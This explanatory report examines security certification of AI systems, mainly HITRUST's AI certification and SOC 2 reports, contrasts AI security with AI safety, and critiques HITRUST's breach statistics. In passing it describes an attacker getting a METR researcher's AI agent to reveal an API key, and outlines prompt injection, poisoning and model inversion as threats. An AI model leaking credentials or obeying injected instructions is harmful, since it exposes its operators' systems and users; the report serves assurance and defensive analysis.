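# Security certification of AI systems: inherited controls and the limits of a security-only assessment

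## Security certificates and how security differs from safety

A security certificate is a formal statement that an organisation, or a system it runs, met a published standard for protecting information. An outside body issues it after an assessment. Hospitals, banks and software companies ask their suppliers for certificates because they cannot inspect every supplier themselves, and insurers and regulators read them too. HITRUST, an American organisation that began in 2007 by helping healthcare companies with privacy rules, now certifies the security of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some schemes let the maker of an AI product reuse its suppliers' assessment results.

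Buyers want a certificate to give them assurance, which is confidence, justified by evidence, that a claim about a system is true. How much assurance they get depends on how the assessor did the assessment and on what the certificate claims. A security certificate may not assure them that a system is safe, because a system can be well protected against attackers and still give a patient the wrong diagnosis.

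### Controls, and who checks them

A control is a technical or organisational safeguard that an organisation should have in place. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) gives examples. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and holds confidential information about companies' unreleased models. It checks the background of new employees, reviews everyone's access rights each quarter, withdraws a departing employee's access within three days, and installs critical security patches within three days of identifying them. None of these controls is specific to AI, and the same list would suit a payroll company.

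Any security assessment involves four roles: writing the standard, assessing against it, issuing the result and relying on the result. Three well-known schemes assign the first three roles differently.

| | ISO/IEC 27001 | HITRUST | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the standard | ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies | HITRUST | AICPA, the American accountants' professional body |
| Assesses | A certification body | An outside assessor firm | A licensed accountancy firm |
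| Issues the result | The same certification body | HITRUST, after reviewing the assessor's work | The same accountancy firm |
| Form of the result | Certificate | Certificate | Signed opinion in a report |

ISO does not certify anyone, and it does not let certified companies use its logo. Accreditation means that an independent body has confirmed that a certification body works to international standards. It is not compulsory, so a buyer who cares about it has to check whether the certification body is accredited.

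HITRUST's *Trust Report 2026* (2026) presents central review as the main advantage of its scheme. Its analysts review every assessment before HITRUST issues a certificate, whereas under most older schemes, HITRUST argues, the assessing firm publishes the result without an independent check. HITRUST competes with those schemes, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison. The accountants who sign SOC 2 reports, however, answer to state licensing law, a code of ethics and periodic review by other accountants. HITRUST also writes the standard it certifies against, whereas ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates.

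### Certificates and attestation reports

A SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) examination produces an attestation report, not a certificate. The organisation describes its system and the controls it uses to meet the AICPA's criteria, and an accountant signs an opinion on both. Amy Pawlicki, a vice president of the AICPA, explains why the difference matters in *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, an April 2026 podcast episode from the Journal of Accountancy. An examination can cover any combination of five topics (security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy), so two companies that display the same badge may have had quite different examinations. Pawlicki compares the level of assurance to that of a financial audit, provided a competent accountant does the work. She says a boilerplate report that an accountant signs without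 taking part has "really zero value".

People ignore all this in everyday usage. Even METR (2026), in an account of two security incidents, refers to its "SOC 2 Type I certification". The loose wording does some harm because the useful part of an attestation report is its text, which shows which controls the organisation chose and which suppliers the auditor left out. METR's auditor also states that only METR's management, users and business partners of the platform, and regulators who understand the criteria and the limits of internal controls may rely on the report.

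A certificate is easier to compare, since every holder faced a standard list or a tailored version of one. HITRUST divides its list into requirement statements, each a single written demand that an assessor scores. The entry-level certificate, the e1, has 43 statements, the i1 has 182, and the most demanding, the r2, averaged 387 in 2025. If a weakness remains but the overall scores are high enough, HITRUST still issues the certificate, along with a corrective action plan that records the weakness, which the organisation must work to fix. In 2025, 65% of r2 assessments had at least one such plan.

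### One date or a whole year

METR's report is a Type 1 report, which reviews the design of controls on a single date. The auditor, Insight Assurance, concluded that METR's controls were suitably designed as of 1 August 2025 and would meet the criteria if they operated effectively, but gave no opinion on whether they did. A Type 2 report also tests whether controls operated effectively. The *2025 SOC 2 Type 2 Report* (2025) for OneTrust, which sells privacy and compliance software, covers both the design and the operating effectiveness of controls from 1 October 2024 to 30 September 2025.

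A Type 1 auditor can confirm that an organisation has a quarterly review of access rights and that the review would catch an account left open after someone resigned. A Type 2 auditor asks for records from across the year and may find that one of the reviews was never done.

Even a Type 2 report describes the past. HITRUST's e1 and i1 certificates last one year and the r2 lasts two, with an interim assessment after the first, and a lot can change in that time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) warns that a sound conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks as developers adjust models and the software around them. It recommends that findings lapse automatically once their assumptions fail. In a modest example from May 2026, nine months after the date of its report, METR accidentally exposed a query tool through its public website for transcripts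 of AI tests. A bug in the tool made it possible to reach unpublished data, some of which came from sensitive models and should not have been in that database. An outside researcher found the bug and reported it. Hackers were probing METR's systems at the time, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug.

### Scope and suppliers

The result of an assessment applies only to the systems, locations and suppliers in its scope. METR's report covers its evaluation platform but not developers' test environments or non-production accounts. In March 2026 an attacker gained access to AI agents that a METR researcher was running on a personal cloud server, behind an app with a flaw that silently disabled the login. The attacker got an agent to reveal a key to publicly available AI models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. The server was almost certainly outside the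 platform that the auditor examined. METR found no loss of sensitive information, and afterwards it clarified its rules on putting credentials on machines it does not own.

Disputes over the boundary are common. In 2025, 15% of the queries that HITRUST reviewers raised on assessments were about scope, and another 16% were about requirement statements that the assessment firm had marked as not applicable.

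Suppliers raise the hardest questions of scope. An assessment can include a supplier's controls and test them, or it can carve them out. METR's report carves out Amazon Web Services, which hosts the platform. METR assumes that Amazon guards its data centres and destroys old equipment properly, and the auditor's opinion holds only if it does. The auditor did not examine Amazon's controls, but METR reads Amazon's SOC 2 report every year. METR's report also includes OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in a software list, but it mentions no control that METR relies on either company to operate.

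HITRUST calls carve-outs, which exclude a supplier's controls from an assessment, a blind spot. Its r2 assessments must score any controls a supplier performs, but the lower-level e1 and i1 assessments allow exclusions. Among certificates with suppliers in scope, 13.9% of e1 and 16.9% of i1 certificates excluded at least one supplier. However, an assessment can include a supplier without testing it again.

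Inheritance means reusing a supplier's validated result for a control instead of assessing the control again. For example, if an assessor has already tested the locks, guards and visitor logs at a cloud company's data centre, a software firm that rents servers there can use that result in its own assessment.

An application provider, a company that builds a product on another company's AI model, depends on its model provider for much more than physical security. Brundage and colleagues hold that an audit of an application provider is fully credible only if the underlying model or system has also been audited.

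### How a safety assessment differs

AI security is the protection of an AI system, its data and its users against attack, theft, tampering and misuse. AI safety means the system does not cause harm, whether or not anyone attacks it. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both, and *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) proposes a separate Chinese word for security. Zhao borrows a rule of thumb from Bloomfield and Rushby, two specialists in critical systems, that safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, while security concerns the harm its surroundings may do to the system.

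*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes safety from security by intent, assigning accidents to safety and deliberate attacks to security. This rule usually agrees with the rule of direction, but the two conflict on misuse. When someone talks a chatbot into helping with a crime, the system causes harm to the outside world, so the rule of direction makes this a safety matter. But the act is deliberate, so the rule of intent makes it a security matter. Zhao lists "foreseeable misuse" under safety and "misuse" under security.

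Security assessors start with an adversary, while safety assessors start with possible harms. In Lin and colleagues' terms, security assessors look for an asset (such as a trained model or patient records), someone who wants to steal or damage it, and a weakness that this person could exploit. Safety assessors list hazards, which are conditions that can lead to harm, and then ask how likely each one is and how bad it would be.

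Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives the example of a program that classifies images of skin as cancerous or benign. If its training images included too few patients with darker skin, it may classify some of their cancers as benign. Her sample worksheet rates this hazard 2B on a grid from an American military safety standard, meaning critical in severity and probable in frequency. The assessors would then propose ways to reduce the risk, rate it again, and repeat until no unacceptable risk remained. A security assessor would instead ask who might steal the images or corrupt the model. The program could pass every security check and still miss cancers, because no attacker is involved.

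### Khlaaf's argument and the reply to it

Khlaaf wrote her paper at the security firm Trail of Bits, when AI developers had begun to adopt the methods of security teams. She mainly criticises threat modelling, the practice of working out who might attack a system and how. She argues that threat modelling alone cannot measure the hazards an AI system poses, because its purpose is to protect the system from the outside world, and a system can cause harm while doing exactly what its makers specified. The usual scoring methods, such as DREAD and CVSS, do not solve this problem because they rate individual vulnerabilities and do not model the design of the whole system. Khlaaf also cites research that finds such scores subjective.

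Khlaaf also wants safety assessments to define their scope differently. A security scope lists systems and suppliers, whereas a safety scope should describe the conditions in which the system is meant to work. Engineers of self-driving cars call this description an operational design domain. They need one because a car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may be dangerous on city streets or in a storm. General-purpose AI models come without such a description, and Khlaaf considers their safety intractable to evaluate because they have so many possible uses. She would have assessors take one intended use at a time, much as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general.

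Khlaaf's complaint about vocabulary is directly relevant to certificates. In cybersecurity, red teaming is a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a real one. AI developers adopted the term for probing a model until it produces something harmful and then updating the model. This is useful for exploring the harms a model might do, but it does not measure how well the model withstands an adversary. Khlaaf thinks "boundary testing" or "stress testing" would be a better name. Terms that imply established rigour can give people false assurance when nobody has done the rigorous work.

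She acknowledges a weak point in her alternative. A safety assessment needs some estimate of likelihood, and she describes estimating failure probabilities in AI systems as an open problem, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. A security assessor can at least check whether an access review took place, which may be one reason AI certification has started with security.

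The obvious reply to Khlaaf is that many AI harms begin with an attack. For example, a hijacked car can crash. Lin and colleagues add prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model text that makes it follow the attacker's instructions, which can lead a chatbot to give its users harmful advice. Zhao describes a self-driving car whose makers have addressed every hazard they identified. An attacker then gets past the check on software updates and changes a setting in the car's perception system, so the makers' safety argument fails because of a security flaw. This kind of failure is an obvious risk for *agentic* AI systems, which take actions as well as producing text. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, defines safety and security separately but studies security for its effect on users' safety.

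Khlaaf accepts most of this. She treats threats as a type of hazard and would make threat modelling part of a larger safety assessment. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) recommends evaluating protective measures separately against accidents and against adversaries, which is compatible with her view, because a measure that reduces accidental harm may still fail against a determined attacker.

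Disagreement remains over what a good security result shows. Safety engineers have a slogan, "if it is not secure, it is not safe", but Zhao points out that this does not make the two properties the same. A secure system can still be unsafe. Brundage and colleagues propose audits of leading AI developers that cover four categories of risk: information security, deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, and social effects such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. A security certificate covers information security and perhaps part of misuse.

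Anyone who relies on a certificate for an AI product needs to know whether it shows that the controls work, whether a supplier's result can be trusted, and what the assessment did not cover.

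## What the HITRUST AI Security Certification checks

HITRUST (2024) launched its AI Security Assessment and Certification on 19 November 2024 for companies that want to show customers that their AI systems are secure. An outside assessor scores the company against up to 44 AI-specific requirements, and HITRUST reviews a sample of the scores before it issues a certificate. The requirements cover topics that an ordinary security assessment may miss, such as who can change a model, where its training data came from and whether anyone has tried to attack it.

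### Who can apply

Only the provider of a working AI system can apply. HITRUST takes its categories from an ISO vocabulary standard. It accepts application providers and platform providers (companies that offer AI services other companies build on). It does not accept companies that only use someone else's AI product, companies that only supply data or testing services, or developers whose software nobody has installed yet.

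The difference between providing AI and using it can be small. In one of HITRUST's examples, a software vendor's product sends online customer reviews to OpenAI's GPT-4o model and turns them into a report. The vendor qualifies for certification, even though it never trained or adjusted the model, because its own system calls the model. In another example, staff at an online job board upload résumés to a chatbot by hand, with standard instructions for deciding which candidates go forward. The job board does not qualify because its website has no connection to the chatbot, although its use of AI affects who gets hired and is probably the more worrying of the two.

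HITRUST defines AI broadly, from large language models to simple statistical formulas and hand-written rules. Its examples include calculators for prescription doses. HITRUST will not certify a system that is illegal where the company operates.

### From an add-on to a separate certificate

For the first year and a half, a company could get the AI certificate only by adding the AI requirements to an e1, i1 or r2 assessment. HITRUST calls the AI part the ai1 when it is added to an e1 or i1, and the ai2 when it is added to an r2. An AI model runs on ordinary servers and networks, and an attacker who controls those can reach the model, so HITRUST will not issue the AI certificate if the company fails the underlying assessment (HITRUST, 2024).

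The AI certificate lasts as long as the certificate it accompanies, which is either one year or two. Under HITRUST's *HAA 2024-008* (2024), the advisory that introduced the rules, the interim assessment of an r2 includes a sample of the AI requirements and any corrective action plans attached to them. HITRUST can revoke the AI certificate without revoking the r2, but a company that loses its r2 also loses its AI certificate.

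HITRUST strongly recommends that a company add the AI assessment if its certified product uses AI, but does not require it. The company also marks the AI platforms it wants to include. A buyer therefore cannot assume that an ordinary e1 or r2 certificate for an AI product means anyone assessed the AI requirements.

In May 2026 HITRUST began to offer the AI certificate on its own. HITRUST's announcement, *AI Trust Requires More Than AI Ambition*, presents this as a more direct route for companies that do not want a broader certification. A standalone certificate is hard to reconcile with the earlier argument that nobody can be sure of the AI without checking the systems it runs on. HITRUST's *Robust AI System Security Assurance*, a current product page, says that both routes build on "a robust base of proven security practices". Neither page states which general security controls a standalone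 assessment tests, what its pass mark is or how long the certificate lasts. The scoring rules described below are those of the ai1 and ai2. A buyer who receives a standalone certificate should ask for separate evidence about the servers, staff accounts and backups that an e1 would have covered.

### Twelve topics

HITRUST sorts the 44 requirements into twelve topics. Software development and access have the most requirements.

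| Topic | Examples of what a company must do |
|---|---|
| Threat management | Keep a register of AI threats, plan defences against them, run security tests |
| Governance and oversight | Assign responsibilities, extend written policies to AI, make sure humans can intervene |
| Development of AI software | Train staff in AI security, control changes to models, verify where models and data came from |
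| Legal and compliance | Identify legal duties and any limits on the use of data |
| Supply chain | Vet AI suppliers, read their model cards, agree security terms with them |
| Model robustness | Remove unnecessary or identifying data, make outputs less precise |
| Access | Restrict who can reach the model, its data and its code, and cap the rate of requests |
| Encryption | Encrypt stored AI assets and traffic to and from the model |
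| Logging and monitoring | Record inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious changes |
| Documentation and inventory | List deployed AI systems and trusted sources of data |
| Filtering | Clean datasets, filter what goes into and comes out of the model |
| Resilience | Plan for AI incidents, back up AI assets |

A model card is a document in which a model's maker describes what the model is for and how it performed in tests. Less precise outputs help because an attacker can use a model's exact confidence scores to copy the model or work out what was in its training data.

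Some of these requirements, such as encryption and backups, apply to any software. But HITRUST tried to leave out general security advice that the underlying assessment already covers, so the AI requirements will have gaps when read on their own.

### Thirteen threats

The requirements respond to 13 threats, which HITRUST's *AI security threats* puts into five groups:

- Availability attacks: an attacker overloads an AI service until it stops responding.
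- Input-based attacks: prompt injection; evasion, which means disguising an input so that the model misjudges it; model inversion, which means reconstructing private training data from the model's outputs; and theft or copying of the model.
- Poisoning attacks: an attacker tampers with the training data or with the model itself.
- Supply chain attacks: a dataset, or a model or piece of code, is already compromised when it arrives from an outside supplier.
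- Threats inherent to language models: confabulation, which means stating false things as fact; disclosure of sensitive information; excessive agency, which means having more power to act than the job requires; and generation of harmful code.

Threats in the last group do not need an attacker. A language model can invent a drug dose in answer to an honest question.

HITRUST compiled the threats from 22 documents by standards bodies, government agencies and companies, and the defences from a similar set of 21. It looked for threats and defences that the documents agreed on and did not try to be exhaustive. This keeps out fanciful threats, but a new kind of attack may not be listed until it is widely known. HITRUST thanks a working group that included staff of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Databricks. They know how companies build AI systems, but their employers sell AI services that these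 requirements cover.

### How many requirements a company faces

HITRUST's assessment software selects the requirements based on a company's answers to three questions. The company states what type of model it uses and whether the model's design and parameters (the numbers it learned in training) are confidential to the company. It also states whether anyone used confidential or regulated data to train the model, tune it, or add information to its prompts through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which looks up relevant documents and sends them to the model with the user's request.

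A rule-based system gets 27 base requirements. Predictive models, which sort or forecast rather than generate text or images, get nine more, and generative models get a further five. HITRUST gives these totals:

| Type of model | Neither | Sensitive data only | Confidential model only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Predictive | 36 | 38 | 38 | 40 |
| Generative | 41 | 44 | 43 | 44 |

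The extra requirements overlap, so reading the total from the table is safer than adding them up. HITRUST says sensitive data adds three requirements and a confidential model adds two, which would give a generative system with both a total of 46. The actual total is 44, probably because both sets deal with encryption and keeping data to a minimum. A company with several models gives the stricter answer to the questions about data and confidentiality.

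The 27 base requirements apply even to a system without machine learning. Security testing is one of them, so the provider of a rule-based dosing calculator has to consider AI-specific attacks when testing the calculator.

### An example: a health-software vendor

Suppose a small vendor sells clinics a tool that summarises a patient's history before an appointment. The vendor has no model of its own. When a doctor opens an appointment, the tool fetches notes from the clinic's records and sends them to a generative model that a large AI company hosts.

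A vendor with a generative model faces 41 requirements. Fetching notes to add to a prompt is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and patient records are regulated data, so the vendor must answer yes to the data question, which raises the total to 44. That is the full list, so the answer about a confidential model makes no difference.

If the doctors typed the notes into the tool themselves, the vendor could arguably answer no, because the question mentions only training, tuning and RAG. The vendor would then have to meet 41 requirements, but not three others on encryption, data minimisation and robustness, although the patients' information would be just as sensitive.

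The vendor adds the AI requirements to an e1. The e1 had 44 statements when HITRUST wrote the AI specification, for a combined total of 88. HITRUST's latest trust report lists 43 in the e1, so the total would now be 87 if the number of AI requirements hasn't changed.

An assessor would then visit the vendor, or at least ask for its records. The vendor must show a register that describes each AI threat and names the part of the system it affects, and the assessor would check a sample of the entries. The vendor must review the threats at least every six months, before it deploys a new model, and after any security incident involving the AI. It must also have made a person accountable for what the tool does and produces.

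Other requirements concern work that only the model's host can do, such as protecting the data that trained the model. The vendor may be able to inherit the host's results for these. But HITRUST applies the rules of the underlying assessment to suppliers, and an e1 allows carve-outs, so the vendor could leave out the host's controls. The clinic would then have a certificate for a tool whose central component the assessment had not examined. An r2 with an ai2 would not allow this carve-out.

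The assessors may be new to AI. In 2024, a working group of assessor firms recommended that the members of an assessment team together know about AI models, AI threats and risk management. It recommended no professional qualification in AI because the subject was too new. The group suggested that a team that had never assessed an AI system keep a note on file explaining how it had made up for its inexperience, for example by training. A clinic could reasonably ask how many AI systems the vendor's assessor has examined.

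### How the scoring works

HITRUST can score a requirement at five levels of maturity, which it calls policy, procedure, implemented, measured and managed. For security testing, these levels mean having a rule that the company will test its AI system, having instructions for the tests, running them, keeping figures on them, and dealing with the problems found in those figures.

An ai1 assessor scores only the implemented level. An ai2 assessor also scores policy and procedure, and the company can choose to add the measured and managed levels. HITRUST sets these pass marks:

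| | ai1 (with an e1 or i1) | ai2 (with an r2) |
|---|---|---|
| Levels the assessor must score | Implemented | Policy, procedure, implemented |
| Average needed across the AI requirements | 83 | 62 |
| Average needed in each domain of the underlying assessment | 83 | 62 |
| Do AI requirements count towards the domain averages? | No | Yes |

A domain is a subject area of the underlying assessment, such as access control or incident management. An ai2 requires the company to do well at more levels, so its lower mark does not make it the easier assessment.

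The AI part passes on an average, so a company can pass with some requirements entirely unmet. If a vendor with 44 requirements scored 100 on 37 of them and zero on the other seven, its average would be just over 84, and it would pass an ai1. With eight zeros it would fail. The seven could include both the security tests and the threat modelling. HITRUST notes in its specification that it allows for deficiencies, as it does in its other certificates. The company may have to draw up corrective action plans for what it missed. A buyer needs the full report to see which requirements scored badly, because the certificate does not show this.

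In an r2, the AI requirements count towards the domain averages, so poor AI scores can pull a domain below 62 and lose the company the r2 itself. In an e1 or i1, they don't affect the underlying result.

If either the AI part or the underlying assessment falls short of the pass mark, HITRUST issues a "validated only" report instead of a certificate. The report can be useful to a customer who reads it, but a salesperson could easily make it sound like a certificate.

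### The red-teaming requirement

HITRUST puts red teaming in a requirement on security assessments, with penetration testing (a staged break-in) as another example of a suitable method. The requirement has four elements. The organisation must carry out security assessments that consider AI-specific threats

1. before it deploys new models,
2. before it deploys new or significantly changed infrastructure, such as a different cloud AI platform,
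3. at least once a year after that,

and it must

4. act on the results by taking whatever measures it considers necessary.

HITRUST tells assessors to sample the organisation's security reports and confirm that the assessments happened on time and considered AI-specific threats, and that the organisation put the necessary measures in place.

HITRUST sets no pass mark for resistance to attack. The requirement does not specify which attacks to try, how many attempts to make or what share may succeed, and it does not require an outside tester. The organisation seeking certification decides which weaknesses need fixing. If prompt injection worked on one vendor's tool once in a thousand attempts and on another's once in three, both vendors could meet all four elements, provided the second had a documented reason for accepting the risk.

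A reader can infer from a full score on this requirement that the organisation tested its system on schedule and followed up on the results. This is useful because many companies release AI features without any such testing. The score doesn't establish whether the system resists prompt injection, or whether it does so better than an uncertified competitor. To find that out, a buyer has to read the test reports, and should check who did the testing and how hard they tried.

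There are reasonable arguments for leaving out a pass mark. Attack methods change quickly, so a fixed set of test attacks would soon be out of date, and it would be easy to prepare for. The acceptable failure rate also depends on the product. A chatbot that recommends films can tolerate more successful attacks than one that can send a patient's records to an outside address. HITRUST says it aims to manage risk rather than achieve absolute security, and it requires each organisation to weigh its defences against its own risk tolerance as part of threat modelling. But when a product handles patient records, the vendor decides how much risk is tolerable even though patients bear much of it.

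The timing of the tests is also partly open to interpretation. The health-software vendor must test before it deploys a new model, but the company that hosts the model may update it under the same name. The four elements do not specify whether such an update counts as a new model. If the vendor and its assessor decide that it does not, almost a year could pass before the next test.

Khlaaf's complaint about the term "red teaming" applies here too, since this requirement accepts a range of exercises under the name.

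### Where the list touches safety

Some of the requirements are also relevant to safety. The organisation must design its application so that humans can intervene if needed. It must also filter a generative model's output and give the model only the access it needs, which limits excessive agency. If the summarising tool can read records but cannot alter a prescription, a mistake by the model is less likely to reach a patient directly.

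Confabulation is the clearest overlap between security and safety. HITRUST warns that the output of generative AI is often completely inaccurate, and that people may rely on it too much because it sounds confident. HITRUST counts this as a security threat, but it is a safety matter under the rule of direction that Zhao borrows. None of the 44 requirements has a heading about measuring how often a model is wrong. The vendor could filter outputs, keep logs and let doctors overrule the tool without knowing how often its summaries omit an allergy. A clinic would need to ask for accuracy figures on records like its own.

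HITRUST is candid about the limits. Its own list of what the certification does not cover includes:

- AI safety, which it defines as ensuring that the system does not harm individuals.
- AI ethics, including fairness and harmful bias.
- AI privacy, such as whether people consented to the use of their data in training.
- Risks from the way an organisation's own staff use AI tools.
- The parts of the EU AI Act that deal with fundamental rights, safety and ethics.

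HITRUST also warns that the assessment does not cover every aspect of security, and refers organisations to its separate AI Risk Management Assessment for the wider set of risks. In a guide to trustworthy AI, HITRUST accepts that a system can be "secure but still untrustworthy", such as one that is free from cyber threats but produces biased results.

HITRUST claims more in its marketing than its specification supports. Its current product page contrasts the certificate with ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI: "Governance shows intent; HITRUST proves AI systems are secure in practice." Under the specification, the certificate shows only that an assessor found most of a list of safeguards in place.

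### The scheme in late 2026

All HITRUST assessments draw their requirements from one master list, the HITRUST CSF. HITRUST added the AI requirements in version 11.4.0, in late 2024. Its *Cybersecurity Press Releases and Advisories* lists four more versions between April 2025 and May 2026. In November 2026, Schellman, a HITRUST assessment firm, reported the release of version 11.9.

The best-documented changes since 2024 concern general security. Version 11.8.0, from May 2026, reworded a requirement on suppliers. Under the new text, HITRUST expects an organisation to review, at least once a year, independent assessments or verifications of every third party with access to its information. That would include the company that hosts the health-software vendor's model, if that company can see patient records.

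HITRUST planned changes for version 11.9 in response to AI models that find software flaws quickly. It began the work after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which drew attention to how fast attackers might exploit such flaws. HITRUST's request for comment, *AI-enabled vulnerability identification changes*, proposed amending five requirements in the e1 and fifteen in the i1 and r2. HITRUST received more than 70 comments before the 1 July deadline and asked organisations to adopt the newest version. The changes apply to the underlying assessments, so a company with only the standalone AI certificate might not have to meet them.

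The red-teaming requirement seems to have changed little. A later copy has the same four elements as the original specification, though it cites newer references, including the 2025 list of language-model risks from OWASP, a nonprofit that catalogues common software weaknesses. HITRUST had planned to add requirements on employees' use of AI in version 12, which it expected in the second half of 2025, but the November 2026 release was still a version 11.

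HITRUST argues that its list of requirements has kept up with attackers. In an analysis from early 2026, it compared the requirements with two public catalogues of attack methods, MITRE ATT&CK and MITRE ATLAS, the second of which covers attacks on AI. The analysis drew on 4,761 articles about threats and reported that the AI certification covers over 97% of the techniques. HITRUST's *Addressing the AI Security Chasm* repeats the figure for the second quarter of the year. The figure comes from HITRUST's own comparison of requirements with attack methods, and it does not measure how often the safeguards stop those attacks in certified systems.

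HITRUST does not appear to have published the number of AI certificates it has issued, so outsiders cannot easily tell how widely companies have adopted the scheme. Its advertised breach-free rate for certified environments also cannot be broken down to show how AI systems have fared. Some companies announce their own certification. HDAI (2026), a health technology company that makes predictive AI products, announced in February that it had earned an r2 together with the AI certificate.

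## HITRUST's breach figures: do certified systems fare better?

HITRUST's main evidence that its certificates work is a low breach rate. It reports that 99.62% of the environments it certifies had no breach to report in 2025. An environment is the set of systems an assessment covers, such as a company's billing platform. HITRUST compares this figure with surveys in which 40% or more of organisations had suffered a breach. It repeated the comparison in an April press release (HITRUST, 2026), on a web page that also advertises "The Only Certification Proven to Work".

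Most of the apparent gap in breach rates between uncertified organisations and certified environments disappears when the two rates measure roughly the same thing. Before that adjustment, uncertified organisations appear to suffer breaches more than 100 times as often.

### How HITRUST counts breaches

The share of certified environments that reported a breach was 0.64% in both 2022 and 2023, 0.59% in 2024 and 0.38% in 2025. HITRUST also states that 0.56% reported one over the four years, but that figure is the average of the yearly rates, not the share of environments that had a breach during the period. An environment that was certified for all four years and faced those rates would have had about a 2% chance of at least one breach.

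HITRUST learns of breaches in three ways:

- Its contracts oblige certified organisations to notify it of any breach in the certified environment.
- At the r2's interim assessment, after one year, the outside assessor must check whether a breach has happened and tell HITRUST.
- HITRUST monitors public sources for breaches that nobody reported to it.

A company can only report a breach that it has noticed, and it has a reason not to report one, because a breach can count against it at the interim assessment. The assessor's check applies only to the r2, which made up about two-thirds of active certificates at the end of 2025. But American healthcare companies must report breaches of patient data to the government, which publishes those that affect 500 or more people, so a certified company would struggle to hide a large one.

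HITRUST quotes an IBM figure that healthcare breaches take 279 days to identify. At that pace, a breach that began in April 2025 would have surfaced in January 2026. HITRUST does not say whether it assigns a breach to the year it happened or the year it was discovered. If it uses the year it happened, the 2025 figure may get worse as more breaches are discovered.

HITRUST's *2025 Trust Report* (2025) defines a security breach as an incident in which someone without authorisation views, copies, steals, uses or discloses sensitive data and compromises its privacy or security. Under this definition, an attack that only takes a service offline is not a breach.

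HITRUST calculates its breach rate by dividing reported breaches by certificates issued, but it publishes neither number, so the year-on-year improvement is hard to interpret. If HITRUST had 1,000 active certificates, the fall from 0.59% to 0.38% would mean about four breaches instead of six, which could easily be chance.

### What the surveys count

HITRUST's best-documented comparison is the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025) from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), in which 43% of businesses had experienced a "breach or attack" in the previous 12 months. DSIT's contractor surveyed 2,180 businesses between August and December 2024.

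The 43% includes any business that noticed a phishing attack, even if nobody fell for the email. DSIT defines phishing as staff receiving fraudulent emails or arriving at fraudulent websites. Of the businesses that reported a breach or attack, 85% had experienced phishing, and only 16% had suffered any negative outcome, such as losing access to files. 2% reported that someone had altered, destroyed or taken personal data.

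That last group comes closest to HITRUST's definition. Two per cent of 43% is about 0.9% of all businesses, or between 0.6% and 1.1% allowing for rounding. HITRUST's rate for certified environments in the same year, 2024, was 0.59%, which is still lower, but by a factor of less than two.

This estimate is rough and may be unfair to HITRUST. It leaves out confidential data that is not personal, and data that an intruder only looked at. Most British businesses are also very small, whereas many HITRUST customers are not. Among large businesses, 74% reported a breach or attack, and 5% of those lost customers' personal data, which comes to almost 4% of all large businesses. HITRUST's rate looks much better against that 4%, but the 4% is based on the answers of about seven companies.

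The newest edition, DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), again puts the total at 43%. About half of the affected businesses (51%) had experienced only phishing, and 1% of all businesses reported that outsiders had got into their files or networks without permission.

Surveys also miss breaches that nobody noticed. DSIT suggests that small businesses may report fewer attacks partly because they have weaker monitoring. If so, the real rate of data theft among uncertified businesses is higher than the survey found, which would again favour HITRUST in the comparison.

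The other surveys that HITRUST cites do not solve the problem. KPMG's 40% covers recent attacks that led to a breach, but only at companies with revenue above $1 billion. The figures from Talker Research (43%) and the insurer Munich Re (47%) have no time limit as HITRUST quotes them, so they could include a company breached ten years ago, while HITRUST counts one year at a time.

### One platform against a whole company

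HITRUST counts breaches inside certified environments, while the surveys ask about entire organisations. If a hospital group certifies its patient portal and a thief breaks in through its payroll system, the group would report a breach in a survey, but HITRUST would record none. The hijacking of METR's server would almost certainly also count in a survey but not in HITRUST's figures.

The difference is wider for companies with several certificates. If a company has five certified environments and a breach in one, HITRUST counts one breach among five certificates, while a survey would count the company as breached.

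Certified companies also differ from others in that they chose to apply, could afford the assessment and passed it. Many probably had good security beforehand, in which case a low breach rate would partly reflect the kind of company that applies. Selection can also raise the breach rate, because customers tend to demand certificates from suppliers that hold valuable data, and attackers prefer those suppliers.

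HITRUST was more careful in its full 2025 report, where it inferred that the breach rate of certified organisations was "likely lower" than that of others. But its web summary, *Highlights from our 2025 Trust Report* (2025), stated that "Only HITRUST is proven to mitigate cyber risks."

A fairer test would compare companies that narrowly passed an assessment with those that narrowly failed. They should be similar in size, budget and attitude to security, so a large difference in later breaches would be good evidence that certification itself helps. HITRUST has the scores, but it would need to track breaches at the companies that failed, perhaps through public records.

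HITRUST could also publish separate breach rates for the e1, i1 and r2. If the longer assessments reduce risk, r2 holders should have fewer breaches than similar e1 holders.

### The 50 largest healthcare breaches

In 2025 the American health department's public portal listed 710 breaches that affected about 61.6 million people. HITRUST checked the 50 largest and found that none had occurred in a certified environment.

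How impressive this is depends on how much of the sector HITRUST has certified. If only one healthcare system in 100 were certified, most lists of 50 breaches would contain no certified system, even if the certificate made no difference.

Suppose certified systems are as likely as others to suffer a large breach, and let *p* be the certified share of the sector. Each breach then has a 1 − *p* chance of hitting an uncertified system, and the chance that all 50 do is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰.

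| Certified share of the sector | Chance of no certified system among 50 breaches |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 78% |
| 1% | about 60% |
| 2% | about 36% |
| 5% | about 8% |
| 10% | about 0.5% |

At a share of 1%, HITRUST's result would be more likely than not even if its certificates were useless. The share would have to be about 6% for the probability of that result to fall to one in twenty, a common threshold for statistical significance.

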